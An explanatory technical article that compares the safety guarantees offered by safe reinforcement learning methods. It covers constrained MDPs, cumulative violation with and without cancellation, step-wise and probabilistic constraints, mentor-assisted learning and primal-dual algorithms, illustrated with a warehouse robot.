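# Safety guarantees in safe reinforcement learning: from bounded violations to zero violations during training

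## What counts as a safety violation and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a warehouse robot, its position, its speed and the locations of the shelves), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward. In much of the theory, training consists of K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. The agent follows one policy for a whole episode, learns from the results, and returns to the start for the next episode. At first it does not know which states and rewards its actions lead to, so it has to explore, which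 means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

A robot that tries the wrong action while learning can break itself or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints in both training and deployment. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the survey traces to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit τ, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. The best feasible policy may have to be random. If a fast route averages 0.2 collisions per run and a slow one has none,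 choosing between them by coin toss before each run meets a limit of 0.1 exactly and earns more reward than always taking the slow route.

Suppose operators train a warehouse delivery robot for 1,000 episodes, with a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode on average. The policies it runs in the first 10 episodes average 0.5 collisions each, and those in the other 990 average 0.09. Whether the training was safe depends on what one counts (each policy's average cost or each collision), how one adds up the counts, how certain the guarantee must be, and whether it covers the training episodes or only the final policy. Papers in this field make these four choices differently but often use the same words for the resulting guarantees.

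### Average cost or unsafe steps

In CMDP theory, an average-cost violation is an episode whose policy has an expected cost above τ, whatever happened in that particular run. The robot's fourth episode is a violation because its policy has an expected cost of 0.5, even if the robot hit nothing, while the five-hundredth, at 0.09, is not a violation even if the robot drove into a shelf. By this count, the training has 10 violations. Another approach is to count unsafe steps, which are single time steps at which the agent is in a forbidden state or takes a forbidden action. Each collision is then an unsafe step, and the expected total is 10 × 0.5 + 990 × 0.09, or about 94.

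Better training does not close this gap. A robot whose policies all average 0.09 collisions per episode never breaks the limit on average cost, but it should still collide about 90 times in 1,000 episodes. Much of the literature would call this "zero violation". A table in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) lists a violation of 0 for most of the algorithms it compares, where 0 refers to expected cost. The phrase "zero violation" needs a note on whether it means no average-cost violation or no unsafe step, and on whether it holds with high probability or with certainty.

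Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, argue that a low average cost is not enough for a robot that must not hit an obstacle at any step. Under a limit on average cost, many low-cost steps can offset a very high-cost one in the same episode. In their model, every state has a cost, a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold, and the violation is the sum of the excesses over every step of training, so low-cost steps cannot offset an unsafe one.

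Counting steps also shows, as averages do not, that a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 50 km/h in a narrow lane, eight metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but it needs roughly 14 metres to stop. Xiong and colleagues call such states potentially unsafe and give the example of a self-driving car that has to learn to slow down early. The safe set consists of the states from which the agent can avoid every forbidden state forever if it chooses its actions well. At 50 km/h, the car is in the safe set when it is 30 metres from the wall but not when it is eight metres away. Given a model of the environment, one can compute the safe set by working backwards from the forbidden states. A safety filter is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would take the agent out of the safe set. A shield is a filter computed from a finite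 model.

### Adding up the violations

Suppose the operators do settle for average cost. Write Cₖ for the expected cost of the policy in episode k. Two totals are in use:

- cumulative violation with cancellation: max(0, Σₖ (Cₖ − τ))
- cumulative violation without cancellation: Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − τ)

The two totals differ only in where the "max" goes. In the robot's case, each of the first ten episodes adds 0.4 to both totals, bringing them to 4.0. With cancellation, each later episode subtracts 0.01, so 400 good episodes bring the total back to zero. By the end the sum is −5.9, which counts as zero. Without cancellation, the total is 4.0 and no later episode can lower it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) takes the positive part of the whole sum, as above. Other papers leave the sum signed, which makes no substantive difference. Papers also call the total with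 cancellation weak violation and the total without it strong violation.

The distinction goes back to Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), who discussed "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. For their algorithms that solve a full planning problem in every episode, they bounded the total violation without cancellation. For those that need less computation, which penalize cost with a weight they adjust during learning, they could bound the total only with cancellation, and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible. A bound without cancellation implies one with cancellation, but the reverse is not true.

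Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero total violation with cancellation and still be unsafe every second episode. If the robot's policies alternate between 0.15 and 0.05 collisions around a limit of 0.1, the total with cancellation returns to zero after every pair of episodes, while the total without cancellation reaches 25 after 1,000 episodes. They add that the problem does not come from loose proofs, because penalty-adjusting methods do oscillate around the limit. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give automated anaesthesia as a case where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Cancellation is reasonable for some limits, though. If the limit is a yearly fuel budget, saving fuel in December does make up for wasting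 it in January.

A proof usually bounds how fast the total violation grows with the number of episodes K. Efroni and colleagues' bounds grow like √K, so a hundred times as many episodes raise the bound tenfold. The bound on the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total has no fixed limit. A bound that stops growing is a stronger guarantee. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only policies from an early estimation phase may break the limits, so the total cannot exceed the length of that phase times the largest possible violation. Zuo and colleagues prove that the total without cancellation is constant up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm aims below the limit at first and reduces this margin as data come in.

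Regret is the total reward lost during training compared with always following the best safe policy. Gains and losses can cancel here too, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best safe one. If the best safe policy delivers 20 parcels per episode, an unsafe episode with 25 deliveries adds −5 to the regret and cancels the +5 from an overly cautious episode with 15. Müller and colleagues therefore count only the shortfalls.

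### How sure the promise is

A constraint on an average does little to limit the spread around it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 in every episode. If only the average damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy earns the same average reward, but one episode in six has no damage and about a third have more than 5.

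Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways to write a safety constraint. They range from a limit on expected total cost, through a cap on the probability of visiting any unsafe state in an episode, to a requirement that every step stay within its limit with probability one. Some of these imply others. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a robot that averages at most 0.1 collisions per episode has at most a 10% chance of any collision in an episode. The converse does not hold, because a robot that hits ten shelves in one episode out of twenty and none in the others has only a 5% chance of a collision per episode but averages 0.5 collisions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that in its setting, too, a suitable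 cost function makes the average limit imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

The probability in a cap of this kind is easy to confuse with the δ that appears in most theorems. A high-probability guarantee holds over the whole of training with probability at least 1 − δ, provided its assumptions are true. Here δ mostly covers randomness in the data, such as an unlucky early sample that can make the agent's estimates inaccurate. With δ = 0.01, a guarantee of no unsafe steps during training means that at least 99 in 100 training runs should have no collisions. By contrast, a cap of 0.01 on the chance of a collision in each episode allows about ten episodes with collisions in every run of 1,000 episodes.

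The two kinds of probability can also appear in one theorem. Zuo and Stradi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in training keeps its expected cost within the limit. Here δ measures the risk that the agent misjudges its policies. Even in runs where it judges them all correctly, collisions still happen at up to the permitted rate. A guarantee that holds with certainty has no δ and covers every run, as long as its assumptions hold.

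### During training or only afterwards

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods for per-step safety by whether they deliver it during training or only after convergence. A paper's title does not always show which. The usual cost signal is 1 after a dangerous action and 0 otherwise. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent trained on this signal learns about a danger only by encountering it, then gradually forgets it once its policy is safe and the penalties stop. Ma, Liu and colleagues instead use a safety index, a number that is high when an obstacle is near or approaching fast. The constraint requires the index to fall or stay below zero at every step, so it can identify a bad action before any collision. The agent learns from experience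 how its actions change the index.

In tests by Ma and colleagues on a standard set of simulated tasks and a driving task with a real vehicle controller in the loop, the converged policies had no violations. But the agent begins without knowing how its actions change the index, and nothing prevents it from colliding while it learns. The "zero" in the title describes the finished policy, and a warehouse robot could collide a thousand times in training before reaching it. Ma and colleagues prove, under assumptions, that the learning converges to the best safe policy. Zhao and colleagues classify the method under safety after convergence and mark it as having no theoretical guarantee of per-step safety.

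Average-cost results have a similar problem. Müller and colleagues note that the older methods that adjust a penalty on unsafe behavior guarantee safety only for a mixture policy, which runs a randomly chosen policy from training. For the warehouse robot, the mixture averages about 0.094 collisions (94.1 / 1,000), which meets the limit of 0.1 even though ten of its policies average 0.5.

The difference matters in practice for language models, which developers often train on human judgements of their answers, with limits on how harmful the answers may be. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people inspect and sometimes deploy the output of intermediate models, and that some training methods also run deliberately perturbed copies of the model to see which way to adjust it. They therefore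 define safe exploration as a property of every policy that the algorithm executes to collect data, including the perturbed copies. In their experiments, a baseline that adjusts its penalty for harm during training repeatedly crossed the limit, while their own method stayed within it. The baseline came closer to the best achievable reward. Their constraint limits only expected harm, so a policy can comply and still give a harmful answer.

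### From the weakest promise to the strongest

Most guarantees depend on something the agent has before it starts. A strictly safe policy is one whose expected cost is below the limit by some positive margin. Some theorems require only that such a policy exists, while others require the agent to have one. The starting margin d is the margin of the policy the agent is given, and the best margin ρ is the largest margin of any policy. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions on average, and the operators give the robot a cautious policy that they know averages at most 0.08. Then d is 0.02. If the safest possible policy averages 0.01, ρ is 0.09, which the robot does not know at the start. Zuo and Stradi measure d from an upper bound on the given policy's cost, and *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) also needs only such a bound, not the exact cost.

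| Promise | What can still happen to the robot | What the agent needs beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final policy is safe | Any number of collisions in training | A hand-designed form for the safety index | Ma and colleagues |
| Total with cancellation grows more slowly than K | The limit broken in every second episode, for ever | The existence of a strictly safe policy | Efroni and colleagues, cheaper versions |
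| Total without cancellation grows more slowly than K | Breaches that become rarer or smaller, with no ceiling on their sum | The existence of a policy within the limit | Efroni and colleagues, full planning versions |
| Total without cancellation nearly stops growing | An early excess such as the 4.0 above, then collisions at the permitted rate | The existence of a strictly safe policy, and a figure for its margin | Zuo and colleagues |
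| Average limit met in every episode, with probability 1 − δ | Up to about 100 collisions in 1,000 episodes | A known strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | Zuo and Stradi |
| No unsafe step in training, with probability 1 − δ | A collision in at most a share δ of training runs | A safe starting policy and a bound on how sharply the dynamics can vary | Methods in Zhao and colleagues' survey |
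| No unsafe step in training, with certainty | No collision, if the model is right | A reliable model of the dynamics | Methods in Zhao and colleagues' survey |

The table roughly orders the guarantees by how much protection they give during training. The final policy in the top row may be far safer than anything in the next four rows, since it aims for no collisions at all. Xiong and colleagues' bound on the total number of unsafe steps doesn't fit neatly into any row. It allows early collisions, which the fifth row restricts, but it grows only with the square root of the number of steps. An average limit allows collisions in proportion to the number of episodes, so the square-root bound is stricter over long enough training.

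Roboticists often use a coarser scale. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three safety levels. At level III the system satisfies its constraints at every time step, at level II it satisfies each constraint with at least a set probability p, and at level I the method only encourages the system to satisfy them, for instance with a penalty. The paper puts limits on expected total cost at level I, which places rows two to five of the table on the lowest level despite their proofs. *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Bouvier, 2024) restates the scale and describes CMDP methods as offering no guarantee of satisfying the constraint. That is too harsh, because a proof that every policy in training meets the limit on average cost is a guarantee, although it allows collisions.

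Brunke and colleagues' formula for Level II applies the probability to each time step separately, so a high probability of safety at each step can still allow violations in most episodes. With p = 0.999 and 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation per episode can be about 63%. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reserves the term in its title for methods that give hard guarantees during both learning and deployment. Such guarantees correspond to the last row of the table and require reliable knowledge of the environment before the first step.

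## Starting with no knowledge: some violations are unavoidable, but they can be finite

The strictest guarantees require a safe policy or a reliable model at the start. Some researchers assume that the agent has neither and does not know which actions are dangerous. Xiong and colleagues point out that zero violation is then impossible, because the agent knows nothing about its environment when it takes its first steps. They aim instead to make the total violation grow slowly or stop growing.

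### Why some errors are unavoidable

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the argument to a choice between two actions, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

Say a warehouse robot faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a charging station and the other to a stairwell it cannot climb out of. If the robot picks the left door with probability p, it falls with probability p when the stairwell is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least 50%, so no rule for choosing a door can bring the chance of a fall below 50% in both cases. The robot can also stay where it is, but then it never charges and its regret keeps growing.

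The problem is much milder if someone carries the robot back upstairs after a fall. After one fall, it knows which door to avoid, so a robot that picks its first door by coin toss falls 0.5 times on average, however long it works in the building. If there are ten doors and only one is safe, a robot that tries them in random order falls 4.5 times on average before it finds the safe one.

The trouble also arises under a much weaker demand than high reward: asymptotic optimality, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell meets this standard, because no action there would earn it more reward.

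Cohen and colleagues assume that no agent can get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. They prove that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability one either cause it or eventually become unable to. Such an agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent that can't destroy itself incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state.

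The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has driven at full speed through a certain doorway nine times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. An agent that stopped at nine would do badly in that environment, which it cannot distinguish from the real one. So it must make the tenth attempt and, by the same argument, the eleventh. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue.

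This result depends largely on the wide range of environments it covers, including ones whose rules change after the tenth attempt. If the rules stay fixed, an agent that has seen an action cause damage once knows that the action is dangerous. The result also does not apply to agents that give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward given its prior beliefs. AIXI may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. They find this reasonable in light of their theorem, though AIXI may then never discover a better option.

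### What can break the deadlock

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) groups earlier work by the assumption it adds to get around the Heaven or Hell problem. The simplest is a known constraint, where the designer tells the agent exactly which actions are forbidden, so it has nothing to learn about safety. Another is a safe fallback, a policy or action that the agent knows is safe and can return to at any time. Methods that use a fallback to achieve zero violation usually also need to know how much slack it has and the largest violation a single step can cause.

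A third possibility is to use similarity between states, so that the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to a nearby one. This does not help with the first step, because the agent must already understand at least one situation. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it either commits to this policy, which can give an arbitrarily negative reward, or abstains and gets zero reward. The reward from committing changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

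Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever a situation lies too far from the familiar one. It divides the remaining situations into small cells and stops committing in any cell where the results so far show that committing does harm. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation the agent meets is very unfamiliar, because committing may be ruinous and abstaining may forfeit all the reward.

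The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor who shows it what to do. The designer can also assume that every error is recoverable, either because someone resets the agent after each episode or because the agent can reach any state from any other. Plaut and colleagues describe this as the most common assumption in the theory. Recoverability does not prevent the first error, but it lets the agent learn from that error and continue, and the methods that aim for a finite number of violations depend on it.

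### Dropping an option at its first damage

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) calculate how much damage an agent causes by starting with no knowledge when errors are recoverable. They argue that finding the safe options is easier than finding the best one. An agent needs many samples to tell apart two options with nearly equal rewards, and can never be quite sure which is better. But if a safe option must never cause damage, a single damaging event proves that an option is unsafe.

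Their simplest version has no states, only A options, of which M are unsafe. Unsafe option i causes damage with an unknown but fixed probability μᵢ each time the agent uses it, and the other options never cause any. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Put every option on a list of candidates.
2. In each round, use some option from the list.
3. If it causes damage, remove it from the list for good.

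A safe option never causes damage, so the algorithm never removes one. For an unsafe option, the number of uses up to and including the first damage follows a geometric distribution, which has mean 1/μᵢ. Adding these up gives a bound that holds however long the agent runs and however it chooses from the list:

expected uses of unsafe options ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μ_M

Suppose the warehouse robot has ten ways of gripping a parcel, and three of them sometimes drop it, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The robot abandons each grip the first time it drops a parcel. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 if every use of a grip that could fail counts as unsafe, but at most 3 if only the drops count.

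Castellano and colleagues call the larger number exposure. The least dangerous grip accounts for most of it, 100 of the 112 uses. If that grip dropped one parcel in a million, the bound on exposure would exceed a million, but there could still never be more than three drops.

They also bound the time the agent needs to find every unsafe option. If it chooses uniformly from the list and no unsafe option has a damage rate below μ_low, the expected time is at most (M + (A − M) log(M + 1)) / μ_low. For the ten grips this is about 1,270 rounds, and with 99% probability the agent finds all the unsafe ones within about 7,100. An agent that does not know μ_low cannot use these figures to decide when the remaining grips are safe. A grip that has worked 5,000 times may be perfectly safe or may fail once in 20,000 uses.

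All of this assumes a limit of exactly zero. If the operators accept one drop in ten, a single drop doesn't show that an option is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues instead run a statistical test on each option, which compares how well the results so far fit two damage rates, the limit and a somewhat lower rate. The algorithm removes the option once the evidence for the higher rate is strong enough. With a limit of 0.1, a lower rate of 0.05 and a 5% tolerance for wrongly removing a good option, the agent uses each unsafe option up to about 146 times on average. Exposure to unsafe options stays finite, but the agent now loses some safe options, and the test may never give a result for options with rates between 0.05 and 0.1.

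### When the damage comes later

Castellano and colleagues extend the method to damage that becomes unavoidable before it happens, as with a car too close to a wall to stop. They use a barrier function B(s, a), which has only two possible values. It is 0 if the agent can take action a in state s and still have some way of avoiding damage forever. It is minus infinity if damage remains possible whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent starts with B = 0 everywhere, so it treats every action as safe at first. After each transition from s to a new state s′, it applies this update:

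B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

Here D is 1 if the transition caused damage and 0 if it did not. Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 is minus infinity, the value drops to minus infinity when the transition causes damage or leads to a state where every action already has the value minus infinity. The value then never recovers, and the agent stops trying that action in that state.

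Suppose the robot enters a short aisle at full speed and ends up one step from the wall. It can brake, turn left or turn right, and all three end in a collision. Each collision sets only the value of the action tried to minus infinity, so the robot must collide three times before all three actions have that value. The next time it enters the aisle at full speed, it reaches a state where no action has the value 0. The update then sets the value of the fast entry to minus infinity too, so the robot learns to slow down before the aisle.

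Longer delays take longer to learn. To measure them, Castellano and colleagues sort the states from which no policy can rule out damage into layers. The first layer contains the states where every action risks immediate damage, the next contains those where every action risks a move into the first, and so on. The number of layers is the environment's lag, L. If every transition that can happen at all has a probability of at least p_min, the expected number of sampled transitions before the agent has found every unsafe state-action pair is at most

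(L + 1) × (S × A / p_min) × log(S × A + 1)

With 50 states, four actions, a p_min of 0.1 and a lag of 2, the bound comes to about 31,800 transitions. Without lag it would be a third of that. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose. It also limits expected exposure, since the number of unsafe pairs the agent samples cannot exceed the total number of pairs it samples.

The bound assumes that the agent can sample any state-action pair. A simulator allows this, but a physical robot has to reach a state before it can try an action there. The assumption also leaves some collisions uncounted. In the aisle, a simulator can return the single transition from the entrance to the last step before the wall, and the agent learns without another collision that the fast entry is unsafe. A real robot that tries the same transition ends up one step from the wall at full speed, so it collides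 a fourth time.

Castellano and colleagues also simulated a robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Each episode started at a random position and lasted up to 100 steps. This is closer to real driving than sampling single transitions, though still hard to do with a physical robot. The robot learned its barrier over two million episodes. An agent that used this barrier while learning to reach a goal succeeded in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner without it succeeded in 49, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison does not count the two million episodes spent learning the barrier.

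### Learning without a simulator

Xiong and colleagues do without the sampling assumption. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts the agent in the same state in every episode, and the agent reaches other states only by acting. The method needs some policy that never enters an unsafe state to exist, but the agent does not have to know it. Nor does it know a state's cost, which lies between 0 and 1, but it gets a noisy reading of the cost on every visit. In every episode the algorithm goes through four steps:

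1. It averages the readings for each state and subtracts an allowance for noise, which shrinks with the number of visits. It marks a state as unsafe only if the reduced figure still exceeds the threshold, so it treats unvisited states as safe.
2. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has led, at least once, to a state that it has already marked for the following step.
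3. It plans on what remains. Among the actions that have never led to a marked state, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. In marked states, where no safe action is left, it ignores the cost and simply maximises reward.
4. It runs the policy and records the new readings and transitions.

The algorithm treats each state and action as safe until it has strong evidence otherwise, so with high probability it never rules out a safe action. The best safe policy therefore stays available throughout, and Xiong and colleagues use this to show that regret, too, grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

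Violations come from two kinds of episode. In episodes where the agent has seen every transition before, it visits only states that it has not yet shown to be unsafe, and each of these can exceed the threshold by no more than the remaining uncertainty about its cost. Over K episodes of H steps, these excesses add up to order √(S × K × H), up to logarithmic factors. In other episodes, an action leads to a state it has never led to before, and the agent may visit unsafe states for the rest of the episode. This can happen at most S²AH times, once for each combination of step, state, action and next state, and it adds at most S²AH² to the total.

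The second amount does not grow with training, but it can be very large. With 50 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, S²AH² is four million. Each step adds at most 1 to the total, so the total can't exceed the number of steps, and the bound gives no extra information for the first four million steps, or 200,000 episodes. The bound describes how violations grow in the long run and is of little use for predicting how many a particular robot will have in its first month.

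In the long run, no algorithm can do much better without giving up reward. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 (about 4% of the largest possible reward) in every environment, then in some environment its expected violation is at least of order √(S × K × H). A rough calculation explains the square root. If the agent spreads its KH steps over S states, it visits each one about KH/S times, so noise can hide an excess of about √(S/KH). An excess of that size on a good share of the steps adds up to about √(S × K × H). An agent that ignored reward could stay below this bound by keeping to the few states it had already found to be safe.

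The square root comes from unsafe states that are only slightly above the threshold. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the agent identifies each one after a limited number of visits. The bound becomes S/gap + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues call this constant, but their proof still contains a factor of log K, so the bound grows very slowly with K. With 50 states and a failure probability of 1%, going from one million to 100 million episodes raises this factor by about a fifth.

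Because these bounds add up the sizes of violations, not their number, one visit to a state 0.9 above the threshold counts as much as 90 visits to a state 0.01 above it. Over a million episodes in the same 50-state environment, the proof allows about 1,100 visits to a state 0.4 above the threshold, for a total violation of about 450, or about 17,900 visits to a state 0.1 above it, for a total of about 1,800. Adding up sizes makes sense if the cost measures something gradual, such as a temperature slightly over its limit. If the cost is the chance of a collision, operators may care more about the number of visits, and the number the proof allows grows with the inverse square of the gap. With no minimum gap, the agent could spend most of its training in barely unsafe states and still stay within the square-root bound.

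In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, SUCBVI's reward settled at that of the best safe policy, while three algorithms for average-cost limits settled at the best reward under their looser constraint. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to costs that depend on the action as well as the state and can change from one step to the next. The extended method also requires only that a safe policy exists, and it limits the total size of violations during exploration but does not try to rule them out.

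### When one error is irreversible

A finite total of violations is useful only if the operators can tolerate each one. Dropping three parcels is acceptable if the robot finds seven reliable grips, but if the first failure destroyed the robot, it could not test the remaining grips. The bounds also apply to each learner separately, so a thousand robots that learned their grips independently could drop 3,000 parcels. Operators can make errors tolerable by training in a simulator or on cheap, replaceable hardware. But a finite total does not protect a surgical robot's first patient, and Plaut and colleagues argue that assuming recoverable errors is the wrong approach in such settings, because a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well later.

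An error rate that falls to zero may not be enough to make survival likely. Suppose the chance of a fatal error is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. Over 1,000 steps the average chance per step is only about 0.65%, and it keeps falling. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1,000/1,001 = 1/1,001.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of its chances at each step. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. They want regret to shrink to zero while the agent asks less and less often.

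They first show that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty, in the worst case an agent either needs help constantly or is almost sure to cause a catastrophe. It becomes possible under two conditions. The mentor's policy must come from a set simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting, where errors are harmless, and copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must be almost as good as asking again. Both the gap and the rate of questions then go to zero as the number of steps grows. The agent ends up about as safe as the mentor, so it will be careless if the mentor is.

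The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments without resets and with infinitely many states. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the rate at which it asks questions falls to zero. The bound on the average shortfall is proportional to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation, so it shrinks slowly when n is large. With ten features, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

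Cohen and colleagues also built an agent of this kind, called Mentee, which hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a large negative reward forever. The mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but they do not claim that it is safe overall. It explores as safely as its mentor acts, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs and they are wrong about a new situation.

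## Limiting the average cost while allowing early violations

A warehouse robot drops parcels, scrapes shelves and wears out its brakes. Most of this damage is small and repairable, and the operators can accept some of it as long as the yearly bill stays within budget. A limit on expected cost suits this kind of harm because later savings can make up for early overspending. Many CMDP algorithms therefore let the agent exceed the limit early in training and bound the total excess.

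### Why a limit on the average is attractive

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes total violation with cancellation as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. An agent working under such a limit also needs little prior knowledge, since it can learn the transitions, rewards and costs from experience without being given a safe policy or a verified model. Some algorithms require only that a policy within the limit exists.

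The agent can also learn the limit itself. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider settings where nobody can state the safe threshold in advance, such as a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads or a clinical trial of a new drug. Their agent receives a noisy reading of the limit at each step and averages the readings from a recent share of the episodes, such as the last half, so that old readings drop out if conditions change. It can then set its working limit to be stricter or more lenient than the average. The stricter setting leads to fewer violations but can reduce reward. With either setting, regret and the total violation with cancellation grow like √K, as they do for comparable algorithms with a known limit. The method still requires a source of readings in the environment.

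Limiting the average cost also makes planning easy when the agent knows its environment. Each policy determines the probability that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so finding the best policy within the limit is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the program has 400 unknowns.

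### Putting a price on cost

An agent that does not know its environment has to plan again as its estimates improve, and solving a linear program in every episode becomes expensive in large problems. The primal-dual method avoids this by charging the agent a price λ, called the multiplier, for each unit of cost, and adjusting the price during training. The name comes from optimisation theory, where the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier the dual one. In the version by Efroni and colleagues, each episode involves five operations:

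1. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. It updates its estimates of transitions, rewards and costs, and adjusts them in favour of actions it has rarely tried.
3. For each action in each state, it estimates the reward and the cost it can expect from there to the end of the episode.
4. It scores each action as expected reward minus λ times expected cost, and shifts probability towards the actions with higher scores.
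5. It updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + step × (estimated cost − τ)).

The multiplier therefore rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the fast route from the earlier example, with 0.2 collisions on average, delivers 24 parcels per episode, and the slow one, with none, delivers 20. Under a limit of 0.1, the best safe policy is the coin toss between them, which delivers 22 parcels on average. The fast route scores 24 − 0.2λ and the slow one 20, so the fast route has the higher score while λ is below 20 parcels per collision. For simplicity, suppose the robot knows these figures, always takes the route with the higher score (the fast one in a tie) and uses a step of 10. Each fast episode then raises λ by 1 and each slow episode lowers it by 1. Starting from λ = 0, the robot takes the fast route 21 times in a row, then alternates between slow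 and fast forever.

In 1,000 episodes the robot takes the fast route 510 times. The total violation is 2 if safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, but 51 and still growing if they can't. The robot never chooses its route at random, because one route is strictly better at any λ other than 20, and at exactly 20 it has no reason to mix them. Only the average over all its episodes comes close to the best safe policy.

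Shifting probability gradually, as in the fourth operation, makes the jumps smaller but does not stop the cost from swinging around the limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time the cost has come down to the limit, λ is too high and pushes the cost below it. Then λ falls until it is too low, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

Proofs for these methods usually bound the total with cancellation because of the same arithmetic. The multiplier rises with excess and falls with slack, so the total with cancellation can never exceed λ divided by the step, which is 20/10 = 2 in the example. A larger step would make the total smaller, but it also makes the multiplier swing more widely. In a known environment, the standard proof bounds the lost reward by step × K × H²/2. Efroni and colleagues balance the two bounds with a step proportional to 1/√K, so both grow like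 √K.

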